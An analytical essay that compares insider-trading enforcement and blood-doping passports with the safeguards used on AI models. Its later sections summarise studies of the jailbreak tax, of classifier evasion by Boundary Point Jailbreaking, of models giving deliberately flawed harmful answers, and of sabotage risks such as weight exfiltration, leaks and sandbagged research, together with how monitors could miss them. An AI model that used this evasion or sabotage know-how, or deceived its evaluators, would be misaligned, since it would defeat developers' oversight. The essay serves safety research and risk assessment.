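*Legal risk and insider trading* (Kacperczyk and Pagnotta, 2024) covers 530 investigations by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, involving more than 6,500 trades in 975 companies between 1995 and 2018. Between the tip and the announcement, the share price moved by an average of 49% for takeovers and 18% for earnings reports. The typical insider placed only two trades, over about two weeks. The median profit was about $95,000, and the median financial penalty was $160,000.

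Their mathematical model describes an insider who knows that larger trades make prosecution more likely and that the penalty grows with the profit. Without legal penalties, this insider trades most heavily just before the news comes out. As the expected punishment rises, the insider does better to trade less and start earlier, spreading the trades more evenly.

Kacperczyk and Pagnotta tested these predictions on two events. In 2014 a federal appeals court in New York, ruling in *United States v. Newman and Chiasson*, made it harder to convict people who had received inside information through social connections. The dollar volume of those people's trades then rose by 31% of a standard deviation. The other event was the tenure of Preet Bharara, a federal prosecutor in New York known for pursuing insider traders aggressively. In his district, a normalised measure of insiders' share of trading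 fell by 67%. In both tests, insiders traded earlier when the legal risk was higher, but the difference in timing was statistically significant only for the court ruling.

Both events changed the expected punishment, not how closely anyone watched the market. Because penalties grow with profits, insiders have a reason to trade less even if the size of a trade doesn't affect their chance of getting caught. So some of their caution was probably meant to limit the fine rather than to evade the monitor.

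### Fewer tips, but better ones

Insiders in Bharara's district also acted on more valuable tips than insiders elsewhere, and the average value of their tips rose by 20% of a standard deviation after his appointment. In the model, the average rises because insiders stop using weaker tips that no longer justify the risk, not because enforcement concentrates the harm in the worst cases.

Suppose an insider learns of three announcements that will raise share prices by 5%, 20% and 50%. If he has little fear of prosecution, he puts $100,000 into each and makes $75,000. Under a tougher prosecutor, he ignores the first two and puts $60,000 into the third, making $30,000. The average price rise he trades on doubles from 25% to 50%, but his total profit falls by 60%. Anyone who sells to him before the third announcement still misses a 50% gain, but he buys from fewer people.

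The published results do not show how far total profits fell, because they are in standard deviations and a few very large cases account for much of the money. The mean profit was $1.27 million, about thirteen times the median. If enforcement made small insiders more cautious but did not affect the largest ones, the total would hardly change. *Does Litigation Risk Deter Insider Trading?* provides some support for a real effect on profits. It reports that insiders' sales became more profitable after laws that lowered the risk of lawsuits.

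Insiders' profits may also understate the harm. After the *Newman* ruling, daily trading volume in companies under that court's jurisdiction fell by about 9% to 10% relative to other companies, according to *Capital-Market Effects of Tipper-Tippee Insider Trading Law*. That fits an older theory that investors withdraw from a market when they expect insiders to take advantage of them.

Enforcement also has a downside, because insiders' trades move prices towards their correct level. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta found that by the end of the insiders' trading, prices had on average moved no more than 40% of the way there, and less in cases with high legal risk.

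### The insiders nobody prosecutes

Those files include only insiders who came to the attention of the authorities. They leave out people who traded too carefully to be noticed, whose behaviour the monitor may have changed most. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta argue that this makes their estimates a lower bound, because surveillance of trading volumes mostly catches people who ignore the risk. As a check, they looked separately at cases referred by exchanges, brokers and industry regulators, where unusual trading had probably given the insider away. Even these relatively careless insiders responded to both changes in legal risk.

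A different bias could work in the opposite direction if a tougher prosecutor encouraged investigators to bring smaller cases. The trades in the case files would then shrink even if traders behaved no differently. But smaller cases would probably involve less valuable tips, and the tips in Bharara's district became more valuable.

Even if careful insiders cut back more than careless ones, the remaining harm depends on how many careful insiders there are. Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, estimated this from 453 prosecuted cases involving US takeovers and earnings announcements between 1996 and 2016. They jointly fitted one equation for the chance that somebody traded illegally before an announcement and another for the chance that the authorities detected and prosecuted the trade. To separate the two, they used variables that should affect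 only one of them. For example, the number of prosecutions in the following year can indicate how hard the authorities were working, but it cannot influence a trade that has already happened.

By one estimate, insiders traded before about one in five takeovers and one in twenty earnings announcements, and the authorities prosecuted about 14% of these cases. At that rate, a fine of $160,000 costs an insider about $22,000 on average, much less than the median profit of $95,000. Insiders also risk prison and a ruined career, but fines of this size alone would not deter someone who cared only about money.

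The estimated frequency of insider trading rose until 2007 and fell after 2010, when the SEC began paying people who reported violations. Over the two decades the chance of prosecution rose, to as much as 30% for earnings announcements in 2016. Reports from colleagues may deter insiders in a way that market surveillance does not, since trading smaller amounts gives little protection against a colleague who knows about the tip. But enforcement budgets also grew during this period, so the reward scheme may not explain the whole decline.

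Patel and Putniņš's estimates assume that unusual prices and volumes before an announcement affect detection but not the decision to trade. They reason that an insider cannot control or easily foresee them. This fits badly with Kacperczyk and Pagnotta's results, in which insiders trade less partly to avoid creating unusual volume. Patel and Putniņš report that their results hold up with other sets of variables, but they still have to infer the number of insiders who evaded detection from those who were caught.

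### A passport for blood

Doping researchers have an advantage because sports federations take blood from athletes whether or not anyone suspects them of doping. A change in doping can therefore show up in blood values across a whole sport, including those of athletes who never fail a test.

Erythropoietin (EPO) is a hormone that makes the body produce red blood cells, which carry oxygen. Athletes began injecting a synthetic version in the late 1980s, and for about a decade no test could detect it. In response, the International Cycling Union in 1997 barred riders from starting a race if their blood values exceeded a limit that was the same for everyone (Zorzoli 2011, *Biological passport parameters*). Skiing introduced a similar rule.

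Extreme blood values became rarer at first. After the ski federation expanded its blood testing, elite skiers' average concentration of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, fell from 162 to 148 grams per litre. Ashenden, Gough and colleagues (2011), in *Current markers of the Athlete Blood Passport do not flag microdose EPO*, report that the average then crept up again while the proportion of young red blood cells fell, a combination that suggests earlier doping. Zorzoli attributes a similar change in cycling to smaller doses of EPO and a return to blood transfusions, so part of the apparent improvement was a switch between kinds of doping.

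The athlete biological passport, which cycling introduced in 2008 and athletics in 2011, replaces the common limit with a personal one. Its software starts from the values normal for athletes in general and adjusts the range after each test. In an example from Ashenden and colleagues, a new athlete's haemoglobin should lie between 124 and 172 grams per litre. If the first result is 134, the range for the second test narrows to 121–156. A reading of 165 would then be suspicious, though it would have been acceptable in the first test.

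In practice the alarm threshold is stricter than in this example, and only about one clean result in 1,000 should exceed it. The software also checks whether an athlete's whole series of results varies too much. After an alarm, three experts review the profile, and they must agree that doping is the only reasonable explanation before the authorities can start a case. Testers also use suspicious profiles to decide whom to target with conventional drug tests. According to *Application of the Athlete's Performance Passport for Doping Control*, authorities have punished more than 100 athletes on the basis of their profiles, and better targeting has led to more positive tests for EPO and similar drugs.

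### How much small doses still do

For up to 12 weeks, Ashenden and colleagues gave small doses of EPO to ten healthy men who did regular endurance training. Their total haemoglobin mass rose by about 10% on average, equivalent to a transfusion of two or three bags of blood. The software checked one sample a month and raised no alarm during the treatment. Its only alarm came before the first injection, when one man's natural values, or a slight error in the measuring instrument, produced an abnormal score.

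The passport missed the doping partly because it measures the concentration of haemoglobin, while an athlete benefits from the total amount. At the second-to-last measurement, the total had risen by 9% but the concentration by only 2%. Like the order of system calls in Wagner and Soto's attack, haemoglobin concentration is only loosely connected to the harm.

The trial does not prove that such doping is safe from detection. None of the ten subjects triggered an alarm, but with so small a sample, the true detection rate could still be as high as a quarter. Ashenden and colleagues also stopped taking samples when the treatment ended, and they thought the software would probably have flagged the men in the following weeks. They did not run urine tests, which look for the drug itself and which they considered crucial for detecting small doses.

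Larger doses are much harder to hide. Clark, Woolford and colleagues (2017), in *Temporal changes in physiology and haematology in response to high- and micro-doses*, gave 16 people high doses of EPO for two weeks, then gave half of them small doses for three more weeks. The small doses preserved the gains from the first phase, but all 16 had at least one suspicious passport value during or after the treatment. In the trial reported in *Sensitivity and specificity of detection methods for erythropoietin doping in cyclists*, the passport identified 91% of the cyclists who received EPO. The paper warns that the figure might be lower in real sport, where doses may be smaller and testers do not know when athletes take them.

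It is less clear whether smaller doses also mean smaller benefits. *Microdoses of Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Enhance Time Trial Performance* (2023) reports a randomised trial with 48 men and women who exercised regularly. After four weeks of small doses, total haemoglobin had risen by 6.7% and average power in a time trial by 4.1%, while neither changed in the placebo group. In *Recombinant Human Erythropoietin Effects on Well-Trained Athletes' Endurance Performance*, Alberdi-Garciandia and Santos-Concejero (2025) reviewed ten studies and found no sign that larger doses had larger effects. If that is right, the passport makes athletes use less of the drug without much reducing their advantage.

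The review's figures leave some room for doubt. Increases in total haemoglobin ranged from 6.7% to 19.7% across the studies, and the lowest figure matches the small-dose trial. The studies differed in duration and kind of athlete as well as dose, and those differences could easily hide a real effect of dose. Performance in sustained efforts, which matters most in endurance sports, improved significantly in only three of the seven studies that measured it. The limbic's *EPO gives no edge to serious cyclists, researchers claim* (2017) reported that one Dutch trial found a small benefit in the laboratory but none in a real race.

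Forcing athletes to use smaller doses may do more for their health than for fair competition. Zorzoli writes that many athletes in the 1990s had so many red cells in proportion to their blood volume that they risked dangerous clots, and a monitor that rules out extreme values should reduce that risk. The harm to rivals depends less on the dose, because a 4% gain in power can decide a race, and the runner-up loses the same medal whether the winner gained 4% or 8%.

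### Fewer dopers or smaller doses?

The introduction of the passport in athletics let researchers look for a wider effect. Faiss, Saugy and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence Estimate of Blood Doping in Elite Track and Field Athletes*, used 3,683 blood samples from the world championships of 2011 and 2013, where officials tested every competitor. They estimated that 18% of endurance athletes were blood doping in 2011 and 15% in 2013, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fewer than 2% of ordinary doping tests give a positive or suspicious result, so most of these athletes were probably escaping detection.

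Even a clear fall would have been hard to interpret because of how the estimate works. Faiss and colleagues combined each athlete's blood values into a single score and compared the distribution of scores with two simulated populations, one of clean athletes and one of athletes on small doses of EPO:

estimated prevalence = (area between the clean curve and the athletes' curve) / (area between the clean curve and the doped curve)

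If the curves do not cross, each area equals the difference between two average scores, so an estimate of 18% means that the athletes' average score was 18% of the way from the clean average to the doped one. This would happen if 18% of them doped as much as the simulated population, but also if 36% of them doped with half the effect on their blood. A fall from 18% to 15% could mean that some athletes had stopped doping, which is deterrence, or that more of them were doping with a smaller effect on their blood.

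The comparison also has no baseline from before the passport, since athletics adopted it in the year of the first championships. Scores were generally lower in 2013, and Faiss and colleagues corrected for this because they saw no biological reason for it. If some of the drop was a real change in behaviour, the correction would have hidden it.

The two insider trading studies measure different parts of the response. Patel and Putniņš estimate whether anyone traded illegally before an announcement, so an insider who trades half as much counts the same as before. Kacperczyk and Pagnotta measure how much insiders traded, but people who gave up insider trading altogether do not appear in their files. The fall in insider trading after 2010 suggests deterrence, and the smaller trades under Bharara suggest dilution, but neither result shows the combined effect on insiders' profits.

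Researchers could better separate deterrence from dilution in blood records by looking at the highest values as well as the average. If half of the heavy dopers stopped and the rest carried on, extreme values would become half as common but remain just as extreme. If all of them cut their doses, the extreme values would disappear and more athletes would have values slightly above normal. Athletes who switched to a method that barely affects the measured values would still look like those who had stopped.

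## Do jailbreaks make a language model less useful to the attacker?

Athletes who cut their doses of EPO to get past the biological passport may keep most of their advantage, and people who misuse language models may also lose little by evading the safeguards. AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and some also run classifiers, separate programs that block conversations that look dangerous. To get past these safeguards, an attacker needs a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to answer what they should block. Many jailbreaks give the model extra work before it can answer the question, so its answers may be worse than usual. If the answers are bad enough, the safeguards reduce harm even when an attacker evades them.

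### Counting answers

Early studies of jailbreaks mostly counted how often a model did not refuse, and many reported success rates near 100%. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) examined what the models wrote. They tried to reproduce a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against OpenAI's GPT-4 and found most of the answers were vacuous or incoherent.

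They proposed scoring each answer instead:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings between 0 and 1. An empty answer scores no better than a refusal. People rated 1,361 answers on the same scale. Counting every non-refusal as a success gave scores that were 0.48 higher than their ratings on average, while the new score was 0.01 higher.

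A jailbroken model might answer poorly because it is still partly refusing, so Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which the model had no reason to refuse. They tested 37 jailbreaks on a model trained to answer anything, and then on ordinary exam questions. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower the quality of answers the most.

That tendency did not protect against an attacker with many jailbreaks to choose from. Taking the best of the 37 for each question gave average scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on three well-known models. But the attacker would have to recognise the best answer, which a novice might not be able to do.

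### The jailbreak tax

A convincing answer can still be wrong, and few people can check answers to dangerous questions. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore used harmless questions with known answers. The researchers made models refuse 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions and 1,000 school maths problems, then jailbroke the models.

The researchers instructed some models to refuse and trained others to. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded the maths problems to mention weapons or crimes, which triggered the model's own safeguards. The strange wording alone might have confused the model, so they kept only problems that it could still solve when the wording was equally strange but harmless, with unicorns in place of bombs.

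The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's normal performance that is lost:

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B

B is the share of questions the model normally answers correctly. J is the share of its jailbroken answers that are correct, leaving out refusals. If a jailbreak lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80 = 25%.

Under the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tried, models lost between almost none and 92% of their accuracy. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, so the models had clearly not lost their abilities when they learned to refuse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model that relied on its own safeguards, lost up to 26%.

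Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often an attack worked and the size of its jailbreak tax. The tax did not consistently rise with harder maths problems, and it was about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion weights as for one with 8 billion. On this evidence, a defender could hope that many jailbreaks will keep making answers worse as models improve.

PAIR, the attack that reduced usefulness most in their tests, was one of the few that Souly and colleagues had judged effective. The two studies may disagree because they measured different things. One wrong number makes a maths answer useless, whereas an open question may still get a useful answer after some rewording. Some of the convincing answers in the earlier study may also have been wrong.

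Leaving refusals out of the formula makes sense, but it obscures how differently refusals and wrong answers affect an attacker. An attacker who gets a refusal knows they have nothing and can try again, but they may spend weeks acting on a plausible wrong answer.

### Safety arguments that counted on worse answers

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains why the company considered its safeguards adequate against people seeking help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak covering the whole subject to be available on no more than 10–20% of days. It counted the poorer answers a jailbroken model gives as a further reduction in risk.

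Part of the evidence came from a public contest to get past an earlier set of classifiers. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first of eight questions, only four succeeded on all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more of work. The graders gave points for details that a version of the model without safeguards usually included. Jailbroken answers that passed scored an average of 4.8 points across the eight questions, about 31% below the unguarded model's 7.0. But contestants could move on once they reached the pass mark, which averaged 4.4, so most had no reason to aim higher. Anthropic thought this probably explained much of the gap.

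A small trial measured the value of a jailbreak more directly. Twenty-four people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology each wrote a plan for acquiring an infectious virus, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. One group of eight could search the internet, another used an unguarded model, and the third used a guarded model with a jailbreak an expert had developed. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The group with the jailbroken model did no better than the internet group, although it had an extra day to make up for technical problems.

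With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

The trial compared the jailbroken model with the internet as well as with the unguarded model. This matters because the tax alone can greatly understate how much of their advantage over the internet attackers lose. Suppose an attacker would get 50% of questions right by searching the internet, 80% with an unguarded model and 60% with a jailbroken one. The tax is 25%, but the attacker's advantage over the internet falls by two thirds, from 30 points to 10. At a tax of 37.5%, the jailbroken model would be no better than searching the internet.

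In 2026 Anthropic adopted the same kind of comparison in a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. The scale measures what an attacker gains beyond the tools already available. The rating is lower if only some of the model's outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to tell which ones. A jailbreak that adds nothing to the available tools gets the lowest rating, however easily it evades the safeguards.

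In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still listed worse answers from jailbroken models as one reason to think the danger was low, though it said it had done only limited testing.

### Better models lose less

Three months later, four Anthropic researchers published a much broader test, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and asked the models multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had developed them against real safeguards. The researchers tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak and benchmark, since a real attacker would also look for whatever worked best.

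They tested the strongest model, Opus 4.6, both normally and at maximum effort, a setting that lets it reason at length before answering. The scores below are averages over the five benchmarks, and the tax is the average of the five separate taxes:

| Model | Normal score | Jailbroken score | Jailbreak tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
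| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

The jailbroken score rose from 41% for the weakest model to 77% for the strongest. If the tax had stayed at 33%, the strongest model's jailbroken score would have been only about 56%. A jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum effort did almost as well as Opus 4.5 with no jailbreak, so on these questions the average jailbreak set the attacker back by roughly one model generation.

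Stronger models lose less mainly because they can do the extra work that a jailbreak imposes. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models and found a correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and success at that extra work. Haiku 4.5 often failed before it reached the question.

Even the 7.7% loss comes mostly from one benchmark, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 25%. It lost an average of 3.5% on the other four benchmarks. Judging by the scores, the cloning benchmark seems to have only 33 questions, so its result is less certain than the others.

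Multiple-choice scores also understate the loss, because a model that knows nothing can still score 25% by guessing among four options. On a benchmark of biosecurity knowledge, Haiku 4.5's score fell from 82% to 55%, which is a tax of 33%, or 47% if only the score above guessing is counted. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the same correction raises the tax only from 2.3% to 3.2%. Correcting for guessing therefore widens the gap between weak and strong models.

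Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend, but they compared models of different sizes from one generation, none of them as capable as the later Claude models. Zhu and colleagues also left out PAIR and similar attacks, which had reduced performance the most in the earlier study. These attacks can remove information from the question that even a better model can't recover. The tax may therefore not shrink for every jailbreak as models improve, but attackers can avoid the jailbreaks that still reduce performance a lot.

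### Evasion at almost no cost

An average over 28 jailbreaks is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model loses when an attacker uses only the best one. Most of the 28 also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers, so the accuracy lost with them hardly matters there. Zhu and colleagues therefore measured evasion and lost accuracy together. They tested evasion with 25 harmful biology requests on the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers.

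With nearly all the jailbreaks, the classifiers forced the attacker to accept blocked requests, a less accurate model, or both. Most jailbreaks were almost always blocked, including some that greatly reduced the model's accuracy. A few elaborate ones got between 52% and 92% of requests through, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. Another got 84% through on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%.

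An automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking avoided this trade-off. It got 92% to 100% of the requests past the classifiers, and each of the three models lost less than 5% of its accuracy. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the loss was 2%.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether an attack damages the answers more as it gets better at evasion. They compared 135 versions of the attack, some of which the classifier rated far less suspicious than others. The less suspicious versions did not reduce accuracy more, and the correlation between suspicion and accuracy loss was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. They ran this check on only one model and one benchmark, and only six versions fell in the least suspicious group.

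They suspect that the attack changes how the classifier judges a conversation but still lets the model answer normally. If so, the classifier has a weakness like that of pH, the monitor that Wagner and Soto studied, whose measure of suspicion had little to do with the damage an intruder could cause.

Finding such an attack still takes money or skill, even if using it costs little. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. In July 2026, FAR.AI found such jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

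A high price for finding a jailbreak can deter attackers with little money or push them towards a weaker model. But an attacker pays it only once, while the jailbreak tax applies to every answer. A jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find works out at $14 a question over 1,000 questions, if the developer doesn't fix the flaw first. Someone who gets the jailbreak from its finder may pay nothing.

### Reasoning and longer tasks

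The jailbreak tax was larger on questions that required more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark depended on reasoning by comparing a model's score when it answered immediately with its best score when it reasoned first. The difference was about 1 point for the benchmark of biosecurity knowledge, where the jailbreak tax averaged 12.0% across the models, and 25 points for a set of very hard science questions, where it averaged 21.8%. They considered the pattern only suggestive because they had just five benchmarks, which also differed in subject and length. Nikolić and colleagues had found no similar pattern when they tested increasingly hard maths problems.

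A small loss at each step could add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all go right, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 82% of the time. If a jailbreak lowers its reliability at each step to 97%, it completes the task only 54% of the time. A relative loss of 2% per step thus becomes a relative loss of about 34% on the whole task. The loss would be smaller if the model or the attacker could notice and correct mistakes.

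Zhu and colleagues made a first attempt to measure how much jailbreaks reduce performance on such tasks. They gave open-ended biology research tasks to an agent, meaning a model that works through many steps and uses tools such as web search. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 that had not been trained to refuse, and it scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%, compared with 8% to 15% on most of the single-question benchmarks. They tested each jailbreak on 30 tasks, and the losses ranged from 2% to 76%.

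The loss to a skilled attacker could be higher or lower than 40%. With the jailbreaks meant to keep the agent's work hidden throughout, the agent left between a quarter and three quarters of it visible, and a real monitor would probably have flagged that part. Hiding all of it might have increased the loss. But the researchers had adapted jailbreaks designed for single questions, and an attacker who designed one for agents might lose much less. Even Boundary Point Jailbreaking caused a substantial loss here, though the researchers attributed this to a poor fit with the task.

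The agent result matters because Anthropic assumed in 2025 that someone trying to make a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If that is right, the loss of usefulness over a long project is a better guide to the remaining danger than the loss on a single question, though it is also the figure with the weakest evidence.

### Can a safety case rely on the loss?

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a safety case (a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough to release) should not rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. Their employer had used this loss of capability as a supporting argument three months earlier, so they had no obvious reason to play it down.

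They acknowledge that they tested only Claude models, but they expect the trend to hold for other companies' models. No other group seems to have published a replication yet. The advice doesn't depend much on the trend, because a safety case that assumes every successful jailbreak degrades the model's answers fails if even one doesn't degrade them. Boundary Point Jailbreaking came close to leaving them intact on the classifier-protected models.

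The more serious limit is that the questions used to measure accuracy were harmless. Zhu and colleagues assumed that a jailbroken model would answer dangerous questions of the same kind about as well, which may be wrong. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that some models respond to harmful requests with answers that sound dangerous but contain subtle, deliberate errors. Every monitor in the study that judged only the model's output mistook these answers for harmful ones, so a count of successful jailbreaks would include them. There is no reason to expect such errors on an ordinary biology question, so the true loss of accuracy on dangerous questions could be larger than the published figures.

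More capable models were better at giving such false answers, which might partly offset the decline in the tax. But the behaviour varied unpredictably even within a model family, and the paper found no clear cause. A developer could hardly rely on it without testing each model.

Zhu and colleagues would still let a risk assessment count a loss measured for the particular model, jailbreak and task. Such a measurement may soon be out of date. A 33% loss for Haiku 4.5 is weak evidence about the next model, and a new attack can remove the loss in the same model.

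## How much does monitoring restrain a misaligned AI model?

A misaligned model would cause harm without anyone asking it to, unlike a jailbroken model, which a person is misusing. Its developer's monitors would therefore have to restrain the model itself. AI companies already let their models write code, run experiments and prepare training data, so a misaligned model would be in much the same position as the dishonest clerk. Anthropic calls this danger sabotage and has published several reports on it, which cover actions by a model that could contribute to a later catastrophe.

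### Tests that count undetected successes

In a control evaluation, researchers assume that the AI model is working against them and test whether their safeguards still hold. The *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one called SHADE-Arena, in which testers give the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task. The model succeeds if it completes the side task without getting caught. Claude Opus 4, the report's main subject, did badly. When it reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch.

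A monitor can have a low rate of undetected success and still allow a lot of harm. Suppose a model tries to delay a research project by ten days. Under one monitor, it causes the full delay unnoticed in 5 runs out of 100 and no delay in the rest. Under another, it never causes the full delay but always causes a four-day delay unnoticed. The second monitor has the lower rate of undetected success, 0% against 5%, but it allows an average delay of four days, eight times as much as the first.

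Another of Anthropic's tests comes closer to measuring the remaining harm. Opus 4 had to do deliberately poor work on machine-learning research tasks without a weaker monitor model noticing. It generally either sabotaged the work so obviously that the monitor often caught it, or did the work adequately, so it had to give up most of the harm to go unnoticed. In a third test, Opus 4 had to misbehave rarely enough to escape occasional checks, and it did extremely poorly under the most realistic conditions.

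Anthropic was not confident that these tests had brought out the model's full ability. The first two tests depend on how the model balances damage against subtlety, which testers find hard to adjust. Anthropic proposed tuning the model's caution so that the model achieves as much as possible while staying below a set level of suspicion. That would measure residual harm much as Urbina and colleagues did for water plants.

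The result would still be only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do. In a March 2026 study of groups of AI models that discuss questions together, existing attacks did little damage when the attackers were told to stay unnoticed, but the researchers found a more damaging method.

### Long plans and single acts

Anthropic's 2025 report was more reassuring about harms that need long, reliable and hidden effort than about harms that a single act could cause. Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of what it had done. Anthropic also found no sign of dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

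At Anthropic, employees reported odd behaviour, an automated system reviewed most internal coding sessions afterwards, and people checked code before adding it to shared systems. Anthropic did not consider any of these monitors strong on its own. But it expected to withdraw the model from important work or watch it much more closely after a handful of clear sabotage attempts, so a model with a long plan would have to avoid almost every mistake.

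Some simple arithmetic shows why repetition matters. By February 2026, according to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, the automated review covered at least 10% of the prompts from most internal users. If it covers exactly 10%, chosen at random, the chance that it misses all of n separate acts is

0.9ⁿ

The chance of escaping this monitor is 90% for one act, 35% for a plan of ten acts and 0.5% for a plan of fifty. But the review only helps if it can recognise a harmful act as harmful. A model that writes slightly worse code than it could is much less conspicuous than one that copies its own weights to an outside server.

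Anthropic rated each route to harm, or pathway, by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest steps would be. It also rated how much reassurance monitoring and related safeguards gave:

| Pathway | Misbehaviour required | Monitoring, October 2025 | Monitoring, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Frequent, simple | Weak | Weak |
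| Sabotaging a few crucial safety experiments | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting weaknesses in code for later models to use | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Fairly frequent, fairly complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking the company's secrets | Rare, simple | Weak | Not listed |
| Copying its weights out and running elsewhere | Rare, complex | Strong | Moderate |
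| Running an unsupervised copy inside the company | Fairly frequent, complex | Weak | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Swaying the decisions of major governments | Frequent, fairly complex | Moderate | Weak |

Monitoring gave the most reassurance about the risk of a model escaping with its own weights. In 2025, Anthropic thought Opus 4 would have to plan an escape in writing, where someone could read it, and would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. Even after escaping, the model would have to pay for computing power without making its supplier suspicious.

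Sabotaging experiments and planting weaknesses in code also require skill and subtlety. Anthropic expected that catching even a small share of attempts would be enough, because staff would then search for the others. Staff could reverse most of the damage from sabotaged experiments if they found it reasonably soon.

Leaks are at the other extreme, because a model that already has access to a secret needs little skill or effort to post it on the open internet, and a handful of leaks could do serious damage. If Schroeder de Witt is right about short secrets, a very small leak might be enough. Anthropic considered leaks the least well covered of the nine pathways, but also the furthest from a catastrophe.

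Deliberately poor research is hard to monitor for a different reason. Each act looks like an ordinary mistake, and the model may not need to reason about it in writing, so the monitor may have nothing to find. Anthropic relied mainly on its finding that the model had no lasting motive to do this. It also thought deliberately poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard, because people took part in all the critical work. In February 2026 Anthropic changed "triple" to "quadruple". This is a rough estimate of the harm that could remain, but the limit comes from human participation in the work, not from an alarm threshold.

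An unsupervised copy of the model running inside the company is an exception to the general pattern. Running one would take complex and sustained effort, but Anthropic still rated monitoring as weak against this threat, partly because even one successful launch could have serious consequences.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Claude Mythos 5 and a stronger internal model called Model 2, treats reversible and irreversible harms separately. Anthropic considered its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment, and from unknown kinds that appear only in particular situations. It considered them only "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm from misalignment that was widespread but had escaped all its tests. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic also raised its overall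 risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz rejected even "somewhat likely". He argued that if widespread misalignment had escaped every test, Anthropic would probably not have protected itself against it. He also questioned the argument about reversible harms, which he summarised as saying that a model would have to think about sabotage so much that somebody would catch it at least once. Monitors already find milder misbehaviour that the company tolerates, and he doubted that dangerous misbehaviour would stand out from it. This objection is serious because an ambiguous alarm may not lead anyone to withdraw a model.

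### What outside reviewers concluded

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports since the first one. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. METR disagreed mainly about what monitors could see. It accepted that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks, but thought that simple reasoning about a bad goal might never appear in writing. Conclusions about the reliability of monitoring might therefore be overconfident.

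Anthropic's training made this more likely, because it had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Anthropic said it had since moved away from this practice, and that METR's questions had exposed internal miscommunication about it.

In March 2026 METR again agreed that the risk was low, this time for Opus 4.6. It was concerned that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected, and that the model could sometimes tell when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests less informative. In May METR reviewed another part of Anthropic's February assessment, on the danger of AI speeding up research, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion.

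The most critical review of Anthropic's monitoring was METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 20, 2026). The reviewers still thought the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

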